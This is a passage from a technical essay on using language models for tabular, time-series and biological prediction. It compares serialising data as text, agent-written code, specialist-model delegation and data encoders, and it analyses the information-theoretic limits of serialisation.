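Some of the strongest results for giving data as text come from data that do not fit into a table. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines in large clusters, and engineers want to predict how efficiently a cluster will run. Google can simulate this, but each simulation takes 1 to 18 hours. The inputs include scheduler settings, times, machine types, and nested job lists of varying length. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) wrote all of this as text and trained a small network to predict the cluster's efficiency.

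The network writes the number one token at a time. For example, it writes 72.5 as a plus sign, the digits 7, 2 and 5, and a token meaning "times 10⁻¹". Developers do not have to set a minimum and maximum value in advance, and they can estimate how uncertain the prediction is by generating several answers for the same input.

The case for this design rests on a limit that applies to any predictor. Let x be everything known about the cluster, y its efficiency, and t the part of x that fits into a table. Then the squared error of any prediction f(t) satisfies

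E[(y − f(t))²] ≥ E[Var(y | t)] = E[Var(y | x)] + E[Var(E[y | x] | t)]

The first term on the right is noise that remains even when the model has all the information. The second is the error caused by leaving information out, and no tabular model can reduce it. For instance, two phone customers might have identical rows even though one has told a support agent that she is moving abroad.

Google's network had only 60 million parameters. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of about 0.9 with the true outcomes across the clusters, and up to 0.99 on some, where 1 means a perfectly ordered list. Fine-tuning on 512 examples was enough to adapt it to a new cluster. Its reported squared error was 100 times lower than a tabular method could achieve, but that limit applies to methods that use only the scheduler settings. The comparison therefore measures the value of the extra information,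 and a tabular model with carefully built columns might capture some of it.

The network also started from random weights, with no training on ordinary language. Its success shows that text is a good format for irregular data but doesn't support the argument from meaningful names.

A successor, described in *Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2025), does use a pretrained language component. The 300-million-parameter model reads written descriptions of programs and neural networks and predicts how they will perform. Its rank correlation exceeded 0.9 for the memory use of short Python programs but averaged only a little above 0.5 across 24 programming languages. On five standard collections of neural-network designs, which it read as text, it ranked the designs by accuracy better on average than graph neural networks, which are built to process graphs. In the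 paper's experiments, pretraining on language also made the model learn faster.

More recent work produces numbers in the same way. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* adds reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score for its whole answer. *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression* (2026) extends the output from single numbers to lists, so that the model can plan how to move quantities between places at the lowest cost.

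### C2S-Scale: a cell as a list of genes

C2S-Scale, from Yale and Google, applies a language model to measurements of gene activity in single cells. Such a measurement gives a number for each of thousands of genes. Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, sort the genes from most to least active and keep only the names of those at the top. The "cell sentence" for an immune cell might begin:

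```
MALAT1 B2M TMSB4X CD3D IL7R
```

The list leaves out the measured values, but a gene's position in it predicts the gene's activity fairly well, with an R² of 85 per cent. The list also uses gene names, which already appeared in the biology papers the model was trained on. The researchers trained models of up to 27 billion parameters on more than 50 million human and mouse cells and related text.

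C2S-Scale was competitive with the specialist models scGPT and Geneformer at identifying cell types. It did better than scGPT and two other specialists at predicting how immune cells respond to combinations of signalling proteins absent from its training data. Adding known gene interactions as sentences made it more accurate at judging whether cells came from the same neighbourhood of a tissue. A specialist without a language interface would need a new input for such information. Rizvi and colleagues did not measure how much the model's prior knowledge of gene names contributed. One way to do so would be to scramble the names, as in the TabLLM experiments.

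Google also used the largest model to look for drugs that make tumours more visible to the immune system. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a simulated screen of more than 4,000 drugs. The model predicted that silmitasertib would increase antigen presentation, the display of molecules that immune cells recognise, but only when a low level of the protein interferon was present. Laboratory tests on human cells confirmed this, and the drug and interferon together increased antigen presentation by roughly 50 per cent. This is a real discovery, but the account covers one drug among many candidates and doesn't include a specialist model running the same screen, so it doesn't show that the text format was necessary.

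Other researchers have found that the approach takes a lot of resources. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes the training as resource-intensive and notes that another project's language models, with up to 13 billion parameters, performed worse than scGPT. In *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026), the researchers decided against a full run of even a 410-million-parameter version because they estimated it would take several weeks on a GPU.

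### General models that are only prompted

Prompted models do best when labelled rows are very scarce. On 32 real datasets, Grushina and colleagues compared language models given no labelled rows with Prior Labs' TabPFN-3 Plus given 16. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, averaged an AUC of 0.722, against 0.732 for TabPFN-3 Plus. The paper's text gives a wider gap, 0.712 against 0.753.

These figures somewhat overstate the language models' performance. Whenever an AUC fell below 0.5, the researchers subtracted it from 1, reasoning that a user could reverse a ranking that was consistently backwards. But a user with no labelled rows cannot tell that the ranking is backwards.

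The advantage is also limited to cases with few labelled rows. On the 24 older datasets, TabPFN-3 Plus rose from 0.696 with four labelled rows to 0.845 with 64, while the language models gained little after 16. Akhauri, Song and colleagues found a similar limit with a much stronger model. They gave GPT-5-Thinking as many labelled examples as its context window would hold, about 50, and it still predicted program performance less accurately than their small trained model on all four datasets. The success of models trained on text is therefore weak evidence of what a general model can do with a prompt.

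Prompted models have a clearer advantage when columns contain free text. Grushina and colleagues tested models on eight industrial datasets with fields such as product reviews and job descriptions. GPT-4o mini scored 0.687 using only the text columns and no labelled rows, while TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.539 with 16 labelled rows. For the phone company, this would mean using the complaint letters directly instead of reducing them to a count of calls.

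A prompt can also include an expert's rules. On 24 artificial datasets, Qwen3-14B scored 0.665 with a description of the task, 0.645 with decision rules alone and 0.862 with both. TabPFN-3 Plus scored about 0.72 with 16 labelled rows. A language model had generated both the data and the rules, so the rules were more reliable than a real expert's would often be. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) instead derives rules from the labelled data and adds them to the prompt.

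### Practical advantages and favourable conditions

Text lets one model accept many formats. The model for predicting program performance handled several programming languages and descriptions of neural networks without a separate design for each. Text also makes it easier to adapt a model when the data changes. When Google installs a new type of machine, a tabular method may need new columns and new training data, but a text model just sees a new word in its input and can learn its significance through fine-tuning.

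Another advantage of prompting a general model is that nobody has to install, host, license or update a specialist model. For a single question about 20 rows, that convenience may matter more than a small loss of accuracy. A company that trains its own text model loses this advantage because it has to maintain that model. Long inputs also make each prediction more expensive.

Rezaee's review of 186 papers finds text-based models competitive in three settings: predictions from very few examples, tasks with a small set of discrete symbols, and knowledge graphs (networks of facts) whose entries have written descriptions. It finds no evidence that they can replace specialist models in general. The experiments with tables suggest that the column names should also describe things the model's training text covered well, and that much of the useful information should be in words.

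A phone company launching a service in a new country would meet most of these conditions. It would have no past cancellations there, but would have clear column names, staff who know the business and a growing file of complaint letters. After a year it would have thousands of labelled customers, and the letters would then be the main reason to use text.

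## Two other approaches: writing code and adding a data encoder

The phone company has thousands of labelled customer records, so it could also use a code-writing agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to train a new predictive model on its own table. Other researchers have the language model make the prediction itself, but give it the data as vectors instead of text. The vectors come from a data encoder, a network that turns structured data into a form the language model can take in directly.

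### From a table to a trained model

Suppose the company's file holds 10,000 customers with known outcomes. The agent starts by running a few lines of code that print the column names, the data types, the number of missing values and a handful of rows. As with passing by reference, the rest of the file stays out of the context window.

Next the agent computes features, which are new columns derived from existing ones. Long-standing customers have had more time to call support, so the agent might divide each customer's calls by their months with the company. For the original five customers this gives 1.67, 0, 0.5, 0.04 and 0.13 calls a month. A fourth rule, "customers who call more than once every four months cancel", now fits all four labelled rows and predicts that the fifth customer will stay. The language model's general knowledge thus affects the prediction through the choice of features.

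The agent then fits a model and tests it:

```
df = pd.read_csv("customers.csv", na_values="?")
df["calls_per_month"] = df.support_calls / df.months_as_customer
known = df[df.cancelled.notna()]
train, held_out = train_test_split(known, test_size=0.2)
cols = ["months_as_customer", "monthly_fee_usd",
        "support_calls", "calls_per_month"]
model = LGBMClassifier().fit(train[cols], train.cancelled)
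p = model.predict_proba(held_out[cols])[:, 1]
print(roc_auc_score(held_out.cancelled, p))
```

This program sets aside a fifth of the known customers, trains LightGBM on the rest and prints the AUC for the customers it set aside. If the AUC is poor, the agent can try other features or another type of model. Once the AUC is good enough, the agent refits the model on all the known customers and scores the current ones. The company can rerun the finished program every month without a language model, and an analyst can check each line.

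The agent could also use TabPFN instead of `LGBMClassifier`. It would then be calling a specialist model through code, so the two approaches overlap. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 papers in *LLM Agents for Time-Series* and observed that agents have become competitive on recent forecasting leaderboards by using strong time-series models rather than replacing them.

Code-writing agents have done well on practical prediction problems. Rezaee cites MLE-STAR, which retrieves existing models and refines them by experiment. It won medals in 64 per cent of the Kaggle data-science competitions in its evaluation. Another system cut the time a company spent designing features from three weeks to one day. Rezaee points out that nobody has yet separated the language model's contribution to such results from the contributions of the search and the tools around it.

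### How answers leak into features

Writing code takes more steps than a single tool call, and each step can introduce an error. Some of the worst errors raise the test score. Suppose the phone company's customers cancel by calling support. If `support_calls` includes that final call, the column partly records whether the customer cancelled. The model will then score well on past customers but do worse on current ones, who have not made that call yet. Testing on held-out rows does not reveal the problem, because those rows include the final calls too.

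That column would mislead a specialist model too, but an agent can also create its own leaks. It might calculate the cancellation rate for each price plan before splitting the table and add it as a column, which puts held-out answers into the training data. Or it might try 200 features and keep those that score best on the held-out rows. Some will have scored well by luck, so the final figure will overstate how well the model predicts unless the agent tests it once more on rows it has never used.

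### Code compared with reading the numbers

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested two open models on multiple-choice questions about properties of time series, such as whether two series are correlated. The models were given the numbers as text in the prompt, access to them only through Python code, or both text and code access.

| Test and model | Text | Code | Both | Random guessing |
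|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

Giving models both text and code worked best every time, partly because each suits different questions. Text did better than code alone on outliers (74 per cent against 65) and abrupt changes (52 against 44), which a model can often spot by looking at the values. Code did better on questions that need a statistical test, such as whether a series keeps the same average and spread over time (46 against 28). On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b used 3.3 times as many tokens with text as with code, and hit its token limit in 27 per cent of text answers but 4 per cent of code answers. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

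Qwen3-Next did worse with code alone than with text, so the approach depends on how well a model writes code. Both models date from 2025, and newer models write better code.

The researchers also had a language model classify the errors, after checking its labels against their own on 36 examples. Models working from text chose an unsuitable strategy in 33 per cent of answers, compared with 10 per cent for models that wrote code. But the models that wrote code more often picked the wrong method within a suitable strategy (24 per cent against 7). One agent wrote a program that tracked a square wave by looking for changes of sign. The program found none in the second half of the series, and the agent wrongly concluded that the wave had stopped. The program ran without an error message, so nothing prompted the agent to reconsider.

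*TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer analyses. Its 240 tasks contain 2,680 turns of conversation about real series from fields such as healthcare, energy and finance. The easiest tasks involve describing the data, and the hardest end in a recommendation. Each task's score is the average of up to five marks, for numerical accuracy, factual accuracy, code correctness, analysis quality and, on the hardest tasks, decision quality.

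Six language models, all writing code, scored between 35 and 40 out of 100, with GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 40. All six lost 10 to 15 points between the easiest level and the next. Most earned high marks for their code and much lower marks for the rest, so code that runs correctly does not guarantee a sound analysis.

Kong and colleagues compared several ways of working with two of the models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3.5-122B, on 100 of the tasks. Writing code scored higher than answering directly at every level of difficulty, partly because a direct answer contains no code and automatically gets zero for code correctness. When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote code, it scored 79 on that mark, which contributed roughly half of its overall score of 39. The gap in overall scores therefore exaggerates how much writing code improved the answers, although direct answers also scored lower on the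 other four marks.

A library of 226 ready-made analysis routines raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 39 to 45, but Qwen's only from 37 to 38. Most of GPT-5.3-Codex's gain came from the quality of its analysis (35 to 61) and its decisions (63 to 76), both of which another language model graded. Adding a fixed pipeline of planning and checking on top of the library lowered all of GPT-5.3-Codex's scores, so more structure around the language model does not reliably help.

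These results do not show whether writing code works better than calling a specialist model, because Rechtorík and colleagues did not test specialist time-series models and the Eywa experiments did not include a code-writing agent.

### SeqMaestro: turning sequences into tables

Code can also turn non-tabular data into a table. A DNA or RNA molecule is a string of nucleotides, written as letters, and standard statistical models cannot take such a string directly. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write short programs that each measure one property of a sequence, such as how often the pair CG occurs. Each measurement becomes a column. The system then fits simple models, including logistic regression and decision trees, and keeps only the ten most important features in each so that a biologist can read the whole model.

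The language model can write all its features at once, or write them in rounds, receiving the results of each fit before the next round. For decision trees, it can also write a new feature at each split.

In one test, the system had to predict how a protein called PTBP1 affects 883 exons, segments that a cell can keep in an RNA message or leave out. It used only the 100 letters on either side of each exon. The best model with features written by the language model reached an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.656 for the best model restricted to single positions and short patterns. The useful signal was the balance of the letters C and U before and after the exon, which is hard to express one position at a time. A decision tree reduced this signal to whether the pair CU appears at least five more times before the exon than after it. PTBP1 suppressed 79 per cent of the exons that met this condition,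 compared with 48 per cent overall.

Written features were unnecessary in another test, which involved predicting where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses. The informative letters lie at fixed distances from the pause, and every type of feature gave an AUC between 0.92 and 0.96. Boosted trees did not do meaningfully better than the readable models on any task, but this is little evidence of how SeqMaestro would compare with a specialist model pretrained on DNA.

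Saveliev and colleagues also guarded against leaks. In a test on mouse DNA, they kept all segments from the same region together in either the training set or the test set, since neighbouring segments may resemble each other. In a test involving the protein eIF4E, they did not tell the language model which protein it was, so that it could not use published findings about it. This risk is particular to code written by a language model. PTBP1's preference for stretches of C and U was already well known, so the features for that task may come partly from papers in the model's training text.

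### How a data encoder works

A language model first looks up a vector for each token, often a list of several thousand numbers. All its later layers work with vectors, so developers can also insert vectors from other sources.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ChatTS*, did this with time series. Their system cuts a series into segments of fixed length, called patches, and a small five-layer network turns each patch into a vector of the same length as a token's. If e(w) is the vector for token w, and f(x) is the encoder's vector for patch x, the language model receives a sequence such as

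e(w₁), …, e(wₖ), f(x₁), …, f(xₘ), e(wₖ₊₁), …

The patches appear where the user put the series in the question. With patches of 12 months, for example, three years of the phone company's cancellation figures would become three vectors between the words "Here are our monthly cancellations" and "Did the trend change after the price rise?" The language model then writes its answer as ordinary text. A question can include several series, each beside the words that describe it.

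The language model has not been trained on such vectors, so it needs training on series paired with accurate descriptions, and few such pairs exist. Xie and colleagues generated them with a program that selects properties, such as a rising trend, a weekly cycle or a sudden spike, and builds a series with exactly those properties. A language model then wrote questions and answers from the list of properties. After training on this artificial data alone, ChatTS improved on existing methods, including GPT-4o with plots of the data, by 46 per cent on describing series and 26 per cent on reasoning about them. The models used for comparison date from 2024.

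BioReason applies the same idea to DNA, but uses an existing specialist as the encoder. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), it joins Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer, both pretrained on DNA, to a small Qwen3 language model. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such a connection. Evo 2 stays unchanged, and a trained linear layer converts its vector h into z = Wh + b, which has the length the language model takes as input. The converted vectors go before the text of the question. The language model learns to write out its reasoning, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning.

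An encoder can give the language model much more information than a tool call can. A tool call to TabPFN might return only the number 0.65, whereas an encoder supplies its internal representation of the data, and the language model can use different parts of that representation for different questions. But the developer needs access to the language model's weights and has to train the connection between the two models. Unlike with a tool call, replacing either model means training the connection again.

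### Removing the language model from forecasting systems

Other researchers used encoders to turn language models into forecasters. Time-LLM, for example, cuts a time series into patches and expresses each one as a mixture of the language model's word vectors. It adds a summary of the series' statistics and passes everything through an unchanged LLaMA model. A final linear layer converts the output vectors into a forecast without generating text.

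Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, asked whether the language model in such systems contributed anything. They took Time-LLM and two systems based on GPT-2, CALF and OneFitsAll, and made three simpler versions of each. One version had no language model. The other two replaced it with either a single attention layer or a single transformer block, both trained from scratch.

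The researchers compared errors on 13 datasets with two measures, making 26 comparisons per system. At least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. This count favors the simpler versions, which get three chances to win each comparison. Time-LLM's language model has billions of parameters, yet removing it lowered the error in 16 of the 26 comparisons, with one tie. On weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simpler versions took about two.

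Pretraining on text did not clearly help either. Tan and colleagues tested CALF with pretrained and with random weights, and with and without fine-tuning the language model. Versions with pretrained weights had the lowest error in eight of 16 comparisons, and versions with random weights had the lowest in the other eight.

In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) replied that such tests were too small and too similar to the training data to show what a language model can add. They trained forecasters built on GPT-2 on 55 datasets together, then tested them on held-out parts of ten familiar datasets and on seven datasets not used in training. They also tested versions with random weights and versions with no language model.

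When the researchers left GPT-2 unchanged, as Time-LLM does with LLaMA, the pretrained version had the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. When they trained GPT-2 with the rest of the system, the pretrained version had the lowest error on seven familiar datasets and five new ones. The unchanged pretrained version also had a lower squared error than the original 2024 Chronos on all seven new datasets, but the comparison did not include Chronos-2.

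In the tests with an unchanged GPT-2, random weights always did worse than no language model, since a frozen random network mostly scrambles its input. The useful comparison is therefore between pretrained GPT-2 and no language model, and six wins out of ten is close to an even split. The result on new datasets is stronger, but it covers only seven. The two studies suggest that a language model adds little when a system trains and forecasts on the same kind of series, and may help with unfamiliar ones.

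Xu and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. They warn that a test is unfair if removing the language model also changes the encoder, the scaling of the data or the effort spent on tuning, and they want comparisons with purpose-built forecasters too. Tan and colleagues still recommend language models for tasks that combine time series with language, as ChatTS does.

### Whether biological models use the encoder

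In biology, the value of an encoder depends on what else the language model receives. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports results for BioReason on two tasks. In the first, the model received a written description of a variant's gene and biological pathway and had to identify the disease the variant causes. The language model alone was right 90 per cent of the time, and adding an encoder made little difference. In the second, the model had to judge from a variant's DNA whether it causes disease at all. The language model alone scored 49 per cent, which rose to 61 per cent with Nucleotide Transformer as the encoder and 80 per cent with Evo 2.

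Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* by shuffling the encoder's input sequence and leaving the text unchanged. They included BioReason-Pro, a successor for proteins, and ChatNT, a similar system for DNA whose questions contained no helpful text about the particular sequence.

| System and task | Text alongside the sequence | Original sequence | Shuffled sequence |
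|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason, disease | gene and pathway | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | predicted functions and protein family | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| ChatNT, splice sites (donors) | none | 0.988 | 0.502 |

The scores are accuracies, except for BioReason-Pro's, which combines precision and recall. Without a real sequence, ChatNT's accuracy fell to chance, but the other two systems scored no lower. When the researchers paired DNA from one case with text from another, BioReason's answer matched the text 97.9 per cent of the time. The original BioReason weights were not public, so the researchers tested versions from a later study.

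The encoder's vectors did contain relevant information. On 165 questions where the text did not settle the answer, a simple linear model using only Evo 2's vectors identified the disease 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for a predictor using only the text. The advantage was small and came mainly from questions about one gene. For proteins, similar linear models could distinguish members of the same family with different functions.

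BioReason's written reasoning also looks better informed than it is. It begins by stating which DNA letter has changed. The version trained with reinforcement learning gave the same change, T to C, in all 145 test answers, whether or not the DNA was shuffled. When Fang and colleagues trained BioReason specifically to identify the changed letters, its accuracy at doing so rose to 67 per cent, but shuffling the DNA still lowered its accuracy on diseases by only about two percentage points. On genomes that were not in its training data, it identified the change only 15 per cent of the time, while always answering with the most common change would have been right 11 per cent of the time.

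A plausible explanation is that training rewards correct answers, and the model can often get those from the text. For the phone company, an encoder for payment histories might add nothing if the prompt contained a support agent's note saying "customer plans to leave". A developer can test for this by shuffling the encoder's input and checking whether the predictions get worse.

### The eight-level scale

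All four approaches use a language model, but they differ in which part of the system finds patterns in the data. Rezaee uses this difference to sort systems into eight levels.

| Level | Set-up | Where the computation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The language model receives only a description of the task | Language model | – |
| 2 | It also receives the data as text | Language model | TabLLM with no labelled rows |
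| 3 | The text also explains the relevant structure | Language model | – |
| 4 | The prompt also includes worked examples | Language model | a table with labelled rows in the prompt |
| 5 | The language model writes code | The program | the LightGBM program above |
| 6 | The language model chooses or calls outside tools or models | The tool or model | Eywa, MLE-STAR |
| 7 | An encoder processes the data first | The encoder | Time-LLM, BioReason |
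| 8 | There is no language model | The specialist | TabPFN on its own |

Giving the data as text covers levels 1 to 4, writing code is level 5, calling a specialist is level 6 and adding an encoder is level 7. The scale does not rank systems by accuracy. Rezaee separately judges whether a model can describe, preserve, compute or learn a given structure.

Researchers can test the scale by removing the language model. This should ruin a system at levels 1 to 4 but do little harm at level 7, where the encoder has already done the important processing. Tan and colleagues' results fit this prediction, but Qiu and colleagues' results on new datasets fit it less well, since GPT-2 appears to have contributed something beyond the encoder.

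Some systems are hard to classify. An agent that writes a program to run TabPFN both writes code and calls a specialist model. SeqMaestro's features are programs, which suggests level 5, but Rezaee puts systems that search for good features at level 6.

The scale comes from a review whose single author selected the papers alone. A check of the selection rule against an independent rater gave only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some details also need checking against the original papers. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the input series raised Time-LLM's error on one set of electricity data by 52 per cent, and by 56 per cent without the language model. The forecasts therefore depended heavily on the order of the data, though most of that dependence did not come from the language model. Rezaee writes instead that shuffling barely changed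 the forecasts.

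## Is information lost when data becomes text?

Li and colleagues offer a proof in support of Eywa, their system for delegating predictions to specialist models. They argue that converting data to text (serialisation) discards information that no language model can recover, however capable. If that held for every table and time series, better language models would never match specialist models. The proof starts from a standard theorem, but whether it applies to a real table depends on what the text leaves out.

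### The data processing inequality

Let X be the structured data, such as a customer's record, and Y the outcome to predict, such as whether the customer cancels. T is the serialiser, so T(X) is the text that the language model receives. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X is no help, and at most one bit for a yes/no outcome. The data processing inequality is

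I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Software produces the text from the data alone, so the text cannot contain any information about the outcome that was not in the data. Each later step is limited in the same way by the text it receives. For example, if five agents debate a table that has lost its decimals, none of them can restore the decimals. Li and colleagues prove that this limit holds for teams of language models in general.

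They also calculate the cost in squared error:

R_T − R_X = E[ (E[Y | X] − E[Y | T(X)])² ]

R_X is the lowest average squared error any predictor could reach from the data, and R_T is the lowest any could reach from the text. E[Y | X] is the average outcome among cases with the same data, which is the best possible prediction from the data. E[Y | T(X)] is the average outcome among cases with the same text. The outer E averages over all cases.

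Suppose the phone company wants to predict who will cancel next month, and its records give the years left on each contract. Half the customers have 0.1 years left (about five weeks), and 80 per cent of them cancel. The other half have 0.4 years left (about five months), and 20 per cent of them cancel. A serialiser that rounds to whole years writes 0 for everyone. Counting a cancellation as 1 and a renewal as 0 gives these results:

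| | Exact value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction at 0.1 years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Best prediction at 0.4 years | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average squared error | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Information about the outcome | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |

The error rises by 0.09. The formula gives the same figure, because each prediction moves by 0.3 and 0.3² is 0.09. Reasoning about the rounded table cannot reduce the error, because the two kinds of customer look identical in it.

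The same mathematics supports using whichever format keeps more of the relevant information. In Google's work on computer clusters, that was the text, because it contained details that the table left out.

### When the text is a complete copy

In the example, writing 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 0 removes the problem entirely. More generally, suppose a program g can rebuild the data from the text, so that g(T(X)) = X. Applying the inequality to this second conversion as well gives

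I(Y; X) = I(Y; g(T(X))) ≤ I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Both ends are the same quantity, so everything between them is equal too. The text contains all the information, and the added squared error is zero.

Most tables can be converted to text without losing information. Computers usually store a decimal number in 64 bits, and 17 significant digits are always enough to restore those bits exactly, so a CSV file written at that precision preserves the numbers in full.

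The text can keep all the information about the outcome without being a complete copy of the data. Equality holds whenever the original data would add nothing about the outcome once a reader has the text. For the phone company, "contract ends within two months: yes" or "no" would keep all 0.28 bits, although nobody could work out the exact contract length from it.

Some serialisers discard relevant information. In the earlier LLMTime example, 812 lost customers became `8 1`, and 808 would have produced the same string. C2S-Scale likewise drops the genes' measured activity. These are design choices, and a developer could keep more digits by using more tokens. Specialist models discard information too. The original Chronos sorts values into bins, and TabPFN ignores column names.

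*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that information does not disappear inside the language model after it receives the text, because different prompts produce different hidden states, the vectors that the model computes from its input. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the proof requires certain conditions, and GPT-2 meets all of them. Under these conditions, the full set of vectors corresponds to exactly one input text, although recovering that text efficiently is difficult.

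### What Eywa's theorem assumes

Because text can be a complete copy, a guaranteed advantage for delegation has to come from further assumptions. Three of Li and colleagues' assumptions matter most:

- **Lossy serialisation.** For at least one kind of data, the best prediction from the text sometimes differs from the best prediction from the data.
- **Specialist advantage.** The specialist's expected error is lower than that of any language model reading the same data as text. There is also a group of tasks that the specialist solves perfectly and no language model does.
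- **A harmless interface.** When the combined system calls the specialist, it does at least as well as the specialist would alone.

The assumption that the specialist has an advantage leads to the earlier result that the best possible Eywa agent beats the best possible language-only agent. Li and colleagues also conclude that an Eywa agent can perfectly solve some tasks that no language-only agent can, which nearly repeats the second half of that assumption.

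They describe the information argument as a justification for assuming that specialists are better, and state that lossy serialisation implies the specialist's advantage under a particular measure of error. But that step is incomplete. Lossy serialisation means that the best conceivable predictor does better with the data than with the text, and Chronos or TabPFN may fall well short of that predictor. A specialist that received the exact contract lengths but predicted 0.5 for everyone would have an error of 0.25, no better than the best predictor using the rounded text. If R_F is the specialist's actual error, it is sure to beat every reader of the text only if

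R_F − R_X < R_T − R_X

The condition requires the specialist's own shortfall to be smaller than the loss from serialisation. If the text is a complete copy of the data, that loss is zero, so no specialist can satisfy the condition. A specialist may still beat every existing language model, but it would do so by using the data better.

The theorem also compares the best possible agents, while the phone company's agent may choose the wrong target column or ignore a good prediction. The assumption of a harmless interface excludes such mistakes. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that opens the file with a program, because its language-only agents receive only serialised data.

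Information lost in converting data to text probably explains little of any advantage measured on Eywa's benchmark. The benchmark stores each task's input as a string. In Li and colleagues' worked examples, the system converts that string back into a numerical sequence for Chronos or a table for TabPFN. The specialists therefore appear to have started from the same values as the language model.

The specialist's answer also has to return as text, and the data processing inequality applies to that step too. Suppose TabPFN correctly gives half the customers a 0.65 chance of cancelling and the other half a 0.95 chance. If the server returns only labels, every customer gets a "yes". The best single prediction for everyone would then be 0.8, which adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the average squared error. Similarly, a range of forecasts from Chronos may shrink to one value per month.

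### Length, cost and truncation

Most tables can be copied completely into text, but the text is often too long to use. A table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns contains 2 million values. If each value takes 8 tokens, roughly what a 17-digit number and its comma need when the tokeniser groups digits in threes, the text is 16 million tokens long. At an assumed $5 per million input tokens, one attempt would cost about $80, if a model could accept that much input.

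A context window of a million tokens would hold 6,250 of those rows, or about 6 per cent of the table, with no space left for instructions or an answer. Using 4 tokens per value would halve the length of each row, so twice as many would fit, but it would also remove many of the digits that made the text a complete copy.

If software cuts the table to fit, Li and colleagues' assumption of lossy serialisation becomes realistic. The record of the customer in question is still complete, but the model has fewer labelled customers to learn from. The loss of accuracy depends on how much the prediction would have improved with 100,000 rows instead of 6,250. It also depends on which rows remain. If the file is in date order and the software keeps only the beginning, the model never receives the most recent cancellations. A random sample would avoid that problem.

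Specialist models also have size limits, although these are generally higher. When Li and colleagues compare response times, they assume that the specialist's running time does not depend on the length of the data. This assumption does not hold for a model that compares rows with one another, because larger tables require more comparisons.

### Information a model can use

Even when the text fits and contains every value, a language model may predict badly from it. Mutual information cannot explain this, because it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the original because such a reader could decrypt it. A reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing.

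Their alternative measure depends on V, the set of predictors available to the reader:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p that any predictor in the set V can reach when it receives X, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without X. The usable information, H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X), measures how much X helps predictors in V predict Y. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the data can increase the usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

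The phone company's exact contract lengths contain 0.28 bits of information about cancellation, but a predictor that ignores everything after a decimal point could use none of it, because 0.1 and 0.4 would both become 0. Replacing the numbers with a yes or no for whether the contract ends within two months would make all 0.28 bits usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a feature makes existing information easier to use but adds no new information. The code-writing agent did the same when it divided support calls by months as a customer.

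Order can matter for the same reason. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that in classical information theory, the total information in a dataset does not depend on the order in which a reader receives its parts. Yet language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. They propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing can extract from data. By this measure, reordering the data can change how much a model learns.

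When deciding whether to delegate, it is useful to compare the information a specialist can use in the data X with the information a language model can use in its text form, T(X). Only experiments can show how the two compare, and the result may change with each new model.

### Describing, preserving, computing and learning

Rezaee separates four abilities that researchers often treat as one. The row order of the phone company's table is a simple illustration, since it should not affect the predictions.

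| Ability | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | The model can state the property | It answers that row order should not matter |
| Preserve | The input still contains what the task needs | A program can rebuild the table from the text |
| Compute | The model's output respects the property | The prediction stays at 0.65 after someone shuffles the rows |
| Learn | The model can acquire the pattern from realistic amounts of data and computing | A few hundred labelled customers are enough |

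The data processing inequality concerns only the second ability. A language model can describe the property and receive a complete table, yet still give a different prediction when the rows are reordered. This is partly because most language models add information about each token's position, and partly because the causal mask lets each token's vector draw only on earlier tokens. Rezaee cites Egressy and Stühmer, who had to replace both features before they could prove that a language model's output did not depend on order.

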